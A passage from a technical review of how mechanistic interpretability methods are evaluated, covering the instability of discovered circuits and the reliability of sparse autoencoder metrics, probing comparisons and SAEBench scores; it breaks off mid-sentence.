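| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuits more than writing new prompts does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. But in the resampling experiment, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits also gave a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new data sets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the underlying data may have differed in other ways.

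Some of the circuits are so small that their overlap is hard to interpret. If a circuit has seven edges, replacing one reduces the overlap to 6/8, or 0.75. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small had an overlap of 1.00, but its circuit consisted of a single edge.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the methods of discovery, averaging and ablation. Across 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The searches therefore found circuits in the same small part of the model, but most of the edges within it were in some circuits and not others.

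In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven methods found Greater-Than circuits that differed from the model on 19 or 20% of prompts, although their overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 9% to 100%. Very different circuits may be able to do the same job, but similar error rates are not enough to show this. On the indirect object task, five of the methods also had equal error rates, at 69%. Their circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and mostly failed to reproduce the model's answers, so the equal rates don't show that the circuits work in the same way.

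Unstable circuits could result from too few prompts or inaccurate estimates of the effects, and researchers can reduce both problems. They could also result from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data would not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it.

### When several explanations pass every test

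Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed non-identifiability in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

One approach was to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. The average circuit had 536 valid sets of labels.

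The other was to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. For each step of the algorithm, they looked for a group of neurons that carried its result. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' values with the ones they took on another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, with 159 possible locations in total.

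As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of valid interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can easily fit them all. When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. A language task imposes many more constraints, but a language model also has many more components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* acknowledges the gap between toy networks and language models, and argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. It also presents the pragmatic reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model.

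### Whether different circuits do the same computation

If many circuits explain a behaviour equally well, a high flip rate might only show that each search picked a different one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this objection in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They built prompts from words in four frequency bands, plus a control set with words sampled by frequency, and ran three searches per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits in total.

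Circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.37 to 0.76 on average, depending on the model. Circuits from two searches within one band overlapped only slightly more, by 0.39 to 0.80. To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all conditions and added those found in only one band. The added edges improved performance in the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as in their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, since it distinguished two rules in small networks trained to use separate components for each.

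A circuit's measured accuracy depends on which edges stay active during evaluation. It can be up to 85 percentage points higher when every edge leaving a selected component stays active than when only the selected edges do. Makou and colleagues kept only the selected edges active because the looser test hides differences between circuits.

Mahale replies that the circuits for the indirect object task are not interchangeable. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt was right or wrong 60.3% of the time, but circuits with the same accuracies would agree about 59.7% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that expected level:

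$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.603 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.015$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the expected agreement. A kappa of 1 would mean the circuits always succeed and fail on the same prompts, and a kappa of 0 would mean they agree no more than chance predicts. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

This is weaker evidence against equivalence than it appears. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, which is chance if the test is a choice between two names, and two circuits that can't do the task will succeed on different prompts. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so their low kappa depends on the few prompts that each got wrong. Makou and colleagues compared circuits that mostly performed well, and they also tested whether edges from one circuit helped on another's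 prompts, which Mahale did not do.

The objection also doesn't solve the practical problem, because two analysts with equivalent circuits could still report different layers. If the circuits are equivalent, the mistake is using a circuit's location to describe how the model works. A statement about the computation they share might still hold when the method changes.

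## Reconstruction error, prediction loss and usefulness in sparse autoencoders

Some researchers describe a model's computation in terms of the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of heads and neurons. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so researchers judge an autoencoder by indirect statistics, and most papers report three of them.

Sparsity, written $L_0$, is the average number of latents active per token. Autoencoders with tens of thousands of latents typically activate between 20 and 200 at a time. Reconstruction error is the mean squared distance between an activation $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat{z}$. Activations differ in scale from model to model, so researchers often divide this error by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

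$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert z-\hat{z}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert z-\bar{z}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average activation. A perfect autoencoder has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the average has an FVU of 1. Some papers report $R^2 = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$ instead.

The third statistic is prediction loss. The researcher replaces $z$ with $\hat{z}$ while the language model runs and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.

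### Loss recovered and its baseline

A rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 is hard to judge on its own, so researchers compare it with the damage from ablating the activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, define loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{orig}}{H_0 - H_{orig}}$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero. On the right-hand side, the fraction divides the damage from the autoencoder by the damage from the ablation. A more destructive ablation therefore raises the score of the same autoencoder.

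If zero ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 12, the autoencoder in the example recovers 1 − 0.3/9, or 97%. If mean ablation raises it only to 6, the same autoencoder recovers 1 − 0.3/3, or 90%. A loss of 12 is also worse than that of a model that gives equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, which would be about 10.8 (ln 50,257). Part of what the autoencoder "recovers" from such a baseline is extra harm done by the zeros, the kind Li and Janson call spoofing.

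All autoencoders on the same layer share a baseline, so changing it does not change their ranking. Comparisons between layers are less reliable because the baselines differ. An autoencoder that adds 0.3 to the loss scores 97% on a layer where zero ablation gives a loss of 12, while one that adds only 0.15 scores 95% on a layer where zero ablation gives a loss of 6.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI encountered this problem with a 16-million-latent autoencoder trained on GPT-4, which recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. They distrusted this figure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even very poor reconstructions score well. They instead estimated how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations,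 GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The compute measure requires no ablation, but it depends on how quickly loss falls as training compute grows. The autoencoder in the example, with 97% or 90% of loss recovered, raises the model's loss by 0.3. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.3, the resulting loss matches that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. If a tenfold increase lowers loss by 0.6, the figure is 32%. Only researchers who have trained a family of similar models can draw the curve needed for this conversion.

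### Why a small error can do large damage

Squared error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated values with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the second. An autoencoder that reproduces the first value and replaces the second with its average has an FVU of 10%, but it removes all the information that later layers use. An autoencoder that reproduces the second value and replaces the first with its average has an FVU of 90%, but it leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

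For a small error $e = \hat{z} - z$, the effect on the output distribution is approximately

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{T} F e$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to a change in each direction. Squared error, $e^T e$, leaves out $F$ and so treats an error in every direction as equally harmful.

Reconstruction error and prediction loss often move together. Gao and colleagues found that when they fixed the number of active latents and varied only the autoencoder's size, squared error and the damage to predictions followed a clean power law. The relation could break when they changed the number of active latents after training. Squared error is therefore a reasonable guide to prediction damage within one family of autoencoders, but a less reliable one across families trained in different ways.

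### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, suspected that ordinary training wastes latents on patterns in the data that the model barely uses. A larger dictionary can split one general latent into several specific ones, which lowers the squared error even if the distinctions make no difference to the model's predictions. They therefore trained autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small with an end-to-end objective. It keeps the usual sparsity penalty, here weighted by $\phi$, but replaces the squared error with the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with the autoencoder ($\hat{y}$) and without it ($y$):

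$$L_{e2e} = D_{KL}(\hat{y}\,\Vert\,y) + \phi\lVert h\rVert_1$$

This objective does not penalize reconstruction error, unlike ordinary training, which Braun and colleagues call local. A third version added the squared error at every later layer, to discourage solutions that reach the same output through different computations in those layers. The table compares three autoencoders at layer 6 that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts.

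| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal sparsity, each end-to-end version increased the loss by less than 45% of the amount the local version did. The end-to-end versions had an advantage, since their training objective was close to the measure of success. Braun and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, but argue that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so optimising for this directly is right.

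But an autoencoder can preserve the model's output without preserving the computation that produces it. The purely end-to-end autoencoder pushed activations at later layers much further from their normal values than the local one did. Two end-to-end runs with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, so many dictionaries evidently lead to nearly the same output. The version that included later layers largely solved both problems. Its errors at those layers were close to the local autoencoder's, and its latents were similar across seeds.

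Braun and colleagues also checked whether language models could explain the latents. At equal sparsity, the local autoencoder and the version with later layers had similar scores. At equal loss, the version with later layers scored higher in two of the three layers tested. These scores are better evidence for the method than the loss figures, because neither version was trained to be explainable. The version with later layers took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

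Later work reduced that price. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) starts with ordinary training and adds a short fine-tuning stage on both measures:

$$L_{finetune} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert z-\hat{z}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, D_{KL}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha$ changes with every batch to keep the two terms, reconstruction error and KL divergence, equal in size. A short fine-tune on both terms gave slightly larger gains than full end-to-end training. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone tended to worsen the reconstruction because, as Braun and colleagues explained, activations can take several routes to the same output. If a short fine-tune is enough, an ordinary dictionary is probably close to one that preserves the model's output well, and some of the unfamiliar latents that end-to-end training produced may have been an arbitrary choice among equally good ones.

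### Reconstructing a network that has learned nothing

An accurate reconstruction contains no more information than the activations it reproduces. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the outputs of a medical image model, BiomedParse, and a general one, DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. As a control, they also used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They used the latents to classify the anatomy in each image and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

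| Image model | $R^2$ of the reconstruction | AUC from the original outputs | AUC from the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 | about 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 | about 0.85 at best |
| Random weights | 0.587–0.915 | | 0.606–0.651 |

The best autoencoders on random weights explained more variance than any on DINOv3, but their latents were far worse for classification. A high $R^2$ is therefore not evidence that the latents mean something. The two trained models support the same conclusion, since DINOv3 has the lower $R^2$ and the higher AUC. The low AUC on random weights does not show that the autoencoders lost information, because the random network's own outputs probably contained little usable information about anatomy. Wesp and colleagues give no AUC for those outputs. Heap and colleagues also used a random-weight control to question explanation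 scores.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Wesp and colleagues report that the best latents recover 90.2% of BiomedParse's performance and 93.0% of DINOv3's. They apparently divided the latents' AUC by the model's, and by that measure random guessing recovers 55% of BiomedParse's performance. Subtracting the 0.5 expected from chance from both AUCs before dividing lowers the two figures to about 78% and 84%.

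### When the wrong features reconstruct better

Reconstruction error does not measure whether the activations are worth reconstructing, which is the problem in the medical study. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) makes a more damaging argument, that a worse dictionary can achieve a lower error even when the activations are good.

Suppose concepts A and B are perpendicular directions of length 1, A is present, and B is present with probability $p$. The autoencoder may activate only one latent, the one for A. If this latent points purely along A, the squared error is 1 whenever B is present, so it averages $p$. If the latent also includes an amount $c$ of B, the average error is

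$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which is lowest at $c = p$, where it equals $p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.6$, mixing in some of B reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.24. The latent reconstructs better because it no longer represents a single concept.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso produced this effect in artificial data with known concepts. In one experiment, two of five concepts were active on average, and one of the five was correlated with the rest. They started training from the correct dictionary but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved the dictionary away from the correct one, and the other four latents each gained a component of the correlated concept. When the correlations were negative, so were these components. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly gain a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter concept.

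In a larger experiment, 11 of 50 concepts were active on average, but the autoencoder could use only five latents. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same five latents. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when sparsity is too strict, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so a better starting point does not help. Karvonen and colleagues call a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient, but if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, it isn't necessary when too few latents are active.

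Allowing too many active latents also mixes concepts, though many latents remained correct in the artificial data. An autoencoder that began with too many recovered when the researchers lowered the number during training, but one that began with too few never fully recovered.

No one knows how many concepts are active in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents' directions. If many latents absorb the same concepts, their directions become more alike. In the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the correct sparsity. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below roughly 200 active latents, and classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near that number. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents.

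The figure of 200 is less firm than the result on artificial data. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the curve mainly to rule out values that are much too low. At 750 active latents, they found signs that the number was too high for some latents and too low for others, so a single correct value may not exist. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, avoid a fixed number by choosing how many latents to activate separately for each input. Gao and colleagues found that activating more latents improved classification but made it harder to explain latents by the words that activate them.

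### Testing autoencoders against simple classifiers

These disagreements led some researchers to ask whether autoencoders help with a task that people already care about. Probing is a common choice. A researcher trains a simple classifier, or probe, to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

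Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used activations at the last token in Gemma-2-9B. For each autoencoder probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

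They measured how much autoencoder probes help someone who already has the standard methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, first without and then with autoencoder probes among the options. Subhash and Josh recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that autoencoders at first seemed to win on some noisy datasets, but only because they had selected the best method by its test score. Selecting on validation data protects against this mistake.

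With plentiful data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected a larger advantage under difficult conditions, but they found no meaningful improvement on average when they reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half the labels. They also tested probes on eight datasets that differed from the training data, where the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, although its description did not refer to language.

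Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. They had taken each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. The choice of baseline turned out to explain much of the difference:

| Autoencoder probe | Competitors | Tasks won by autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
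| Highest activation in the prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token, or a probe that learns which tokens to weight | 8.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, so the rows may differ by only a handful of tasks. Still, the pattern shows how giving one side access to more of the prompt can produce an improvement.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a single task in more depth. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). They used 4,046 training examples and tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe achieved an AUC of 0.999 on the test examples. Probes on a single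 latent could not fit even the training data well. Probes on around 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

The team also trained linear probes on the full reconstruction, so these probes were not limited to a few latents. The table shows their drop in AUC relative to probes trained on the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Training data | Familiar test data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
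|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction appears to preserve everything relevant to the task on familiar data, but the loss is 16 to 27 times as large on new data. A test on familiar data alone would not have shown this difference. Similarly, an average prediction loss can fail to show that a reconstruction has removed information that matters only for a particular task.

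Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, citing both their probing results and other groups' negative results on steering models and removing knowledge from them. They still expected autoencoders to be useful in some situations. For example, they had used latents to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A probe could have exploited this accidental difference, so the team removed it before comparing the methods. The linear probe therefore benefited from a correction that the autoencoder had made possible. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to make similar discoveries in two datasets, but later reproduced them with ordinary probes.

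### Whether probing is a fair test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments do not test the main claims about autoencoders. Even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not produce a better classifier, because the advantage depends on the separate assumption that classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. Marks considered the arguments for that assumption fairly weak to begin with. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the descriptions of the latents and remove those irrelevant to the task.

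A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counted against autoencoders. They said slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap implied that the autoencoder had not found the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the autoencoder was poor. If the first explanation is right, an autoencoder that lacks a latent for harmful intent is describing the model correctly.

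A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh pointed out that their experiment used the same layer for every task. If the model does not represent the relevant concept at that layer, even a perfect autoencoder has no latent for it, while an ordinary probe can combine many weakly related signals. One of the researchers doubted that this would make a big difference but agreed that it somewhat favoured the ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy and accept that even the model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage.

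Marks saw more promise in problems where nobody has labelled data for the thing to be removed. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted professions from biographies had also learned to use gender. Researchers could find the latents related to gender and remove them without a dataset that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepted that this weakened the evidence. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

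By 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, had offered a partial explanation for the poor results. If most public autoencoders activate too few latents, researchers have been testing damaged dictionaries. This fits the finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that less sparse autoencoders made better probes. The explanation does not account for all of their results, because their main experiments already used the least sparse autoencoder available at each size they chose. *Sparse but Wrong* also compares autoencoders only with one another, so it does not show that a better choice of sparsity would close the gap with ordinary probes.

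The strongest remaining case for autoencoders is exploration, because they can suggest patterns that nobody thought to label. Training a probe requires labels, so the researcher must already know what to look for. In the discussion with Marks, a DeepMind researcher compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which people use to form hypotheses about data without claiming to have found its true structure. Wesp and colleagues use autoencoders in a similar way. Their classifiers kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC with only ten latents, and they present the lost accuracy as a trade-off for features that a clinician can inspect.

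## Which sparse autoencoder design is better

Researchers have proposed many ways to train a sparse autoencoder, and most papers defend a new one by showing lower reconstruction error with the same number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can do well on this comparison and still give no insight into the model. With unlimited latents, it could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly using a single active latent. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare designs on properties that users care about, and scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight metrics. Two of the metrics are loss recovered and the autointerpretability score, and the others measure how well latents match or separate particular concepts.

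### What SAEBench measures

Sparse probing covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a text is in a given language. For each task, the benchmark trains the kind of probe that Kantamneni and colleagues used, limited to the $k$ most relevant latents. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means that one latent nearly matches the concept.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that should tell professors from nurses. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. The benchmark removes the $n$ latents most closely associated with gender and tests the classifier, without retraining, on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

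$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

where $A_{base}$ and $A_{abl}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept. If removing latents raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and the ideal classifier reaches 95%, the score is 10/25, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need correlated labels. The benchmark trains a classifier for each of several professions, removes the latents most relevant to one profession at a time, and measures how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The score is the average drop for the targeted classifiers minus the average drop for the others. If removing the latents for accountants lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points for accountants and 2 for the other professions, that would contribute 0.10 to the average.

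RAVEL tests whether latents allow a selective edit. The benchmark copies chosen latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) but still gives French as the language spoken there (the isolation score). The disentanglement score averages the two.

The remaining metrics are unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous biology knowledge without affecting other subjects, and feature absorption.

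### Matryoshka autoencoders and the reversed ranking

Absorption is a side effect of rewarding sparsity. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a dictionary with one latent for commas and another for punctuation has to activate both on every comma. Adding the punctuation direction to the comma latent lets the punctuation latent stay inactive on commas. The reconstruction is equally good with one fewer active latent, but the "punctuation" latent now activates only on punctuation other than commas.

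Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, countered this by training nested dictionaries at the same time. Apart from a standard auxiliary term, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert z - \hat{z}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{z}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. They used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If the punctuation latent is among the first 2,048 and the comma latent is not, the smallest dictionary can represent commas as punctuation only by activating the punctuation latent.

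Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with BatchTopK, a design that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. Both autoencoders averaged 40 active latents, and the absorption test measured how well they represented the first letters of words.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

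SAEBench shows the same reversal across more designs. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven designs. With 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL.

The effect of dictionary size also depends on the metric. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and autointerpretability scores for every design, but on SCR most designs got worse while Matryoshka generally improved. However, Matryoshka often lost its lead above 200 active latents, and its SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker representation of the concepts tested.

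BatchTopK still reconstructs better and Matryoshka still has less absorption when both are retrained with different seeds. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each design five times. On a reconstruction score based on KL divergence, where 1 is perfect, BatchTopK scored 0.9621 ± 0.0006 and Matryoshka 0.9597 ± 0.0008. Their absorption rates were 0.191 ± 0.024 and 0.036 ± 0.007, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on either measure. The researchers' own design, which discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a concept, reached an absorption rate of 0.066 with no loss of reconstruction, so reducing absorption doesn't require worse reconstruction.

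### How much a score varies for the same autoencoder

Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, audited the benchmark's general quality metrics in May 2026. The audit also covered sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that SAEBench added after publication. This version uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues and chooses each classifier's regularisation strength by cross-validation.

The audit began with five scorings of one unchanged public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, so all the variation came from the benchmark. From this variation, Chanin calculated how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be before a single run of each is enough to tell them apart. If one score has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two independent scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. Five runs give only a rough estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so the calculation uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom,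 which requires a wider margin than the normal distribution. For a two-sided test at the 5% level,

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
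| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

For sparse probing with five latents, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.003, or 0.012, which is about 1.4% of the score. For TPP with 50 latents, it is 3.93 × 0.021, or 0.083, which is 88% of the score. Another autoencoder would have to score below 0.011 or above 0.177 on TPP for the difference between single runs of the two to be reliable.

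Averaging several runs of each autoencoder lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, the multiplier falls from 3.93 to about 2.27 with three runs and 1.46 with five. The audit itself reports 1.6 and 1.0, but these values don't follow from the formula. Even with five runs, the threshold for TPP with 50 latents would be 0.031, which is a third of the score.

A metric with a small threshold may still fail to separate designs if their scores are close together. Karvonen and colleagues noted that sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range. RAVEL's average score is reliable, but the balance between changing the intended fact (cause) and sparing the others (isolation) is not. The cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so their average would vary by about 0.013 if they were independent. It varied by only 0.001, which means that a gain in one almost exactly offset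 a loss in the other.

Jin and colleagues report SCR scores of 0.117 for Matryoshka, 0.105 for their own design and 0.035 for BatchTopK, without error bars. With the threshold for ten latents as a rough guide, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK is real, but its lead over their design could be noise. On TPP, Matryoshka leads BatchTopK by 0.033, just short of the corresponding threshold of 0.039. These comparisons are approximate because noise levels differ between autoencoders by up to a factor of about two, and repeated scoring doesn't capture variation from retraining.

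### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four autoencoders (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with 50 or 100 active latents) on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular checkpoints. Reconstruction error, both forms of sparse probing, autointerpretability and RAVEL disentanglement all improved during training.

TPP and SCR were less consistent. TPP rose for all four autoencoders when the benchmark removed 10 latents or fewer, and fell for all four when it removed 50 or more. When the benchmark removed 10 latents, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for one BatchTopK autoencoder and by 0.033 for the other. Over the 1.4 billion tokens the trend covers, these are drops of about 0.09 and 0.05, both larger than the 0.031 threshold. For Matryoshka, SCR fell clearly only when the benchmark removed 50 latents or more.

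Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a sign of a bad metric, since it implies that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. But training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and *Sparse but Wrong* had shown that this can move a correct dictionary away from the true concepts. The score could therefore be falling because the autoencoder is getting worse. Testing which explanation is right requires data with known concepts.

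The checkpoints also show how well each metric separates designs. Chanin divided the spread between the autoencoders' average scores by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for autointerpretability. It was about 1 for RAVEL's cause score, so using that score at a single checkpoint to pick the best design would be close to choosing at random.

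### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Most papers compare designs that differ much less than these four. To reproduce that situation, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, from one to four. Each variant had three training seeds, and each run had nine usable checkpoints. The audit divided each metric's variance into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

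Differences between variants made up more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 metrics. In simulations of pure noise, differences this large appeared less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were basic measures (squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of latents in use). The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. About a dozen more metrics showed weaker signs of a difference.

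RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful because the simulation treated all scores as independent, although the nine scores from each training run share a seed. Seeds accounted for 26% of the variance in RAVEL disentanglement, and variants for 25%. Different seeds' rankings of the four variants had an average correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for the two sae-probes metrics and 1.00 for reconstruction error.

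Nine metrics had a different winner for each of the three seeds, including sparse probing with one latent and both SCR and TPP with ten latents. A lab that trained each variant once would have reported whichever winner its seed produced. This count illustrates the effect of the seed but isn't further proof of it, because winners chosen at random from four variants would all differ across three seeds 37.5% of the time.

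The metrics also disagree with one another. Chanin computed the rank correlation between each pair of metrics, leaving out those whose spread between autoencoders was smaller than their fluctuation between checkpoints. The average was 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. For four items, rank correlation is

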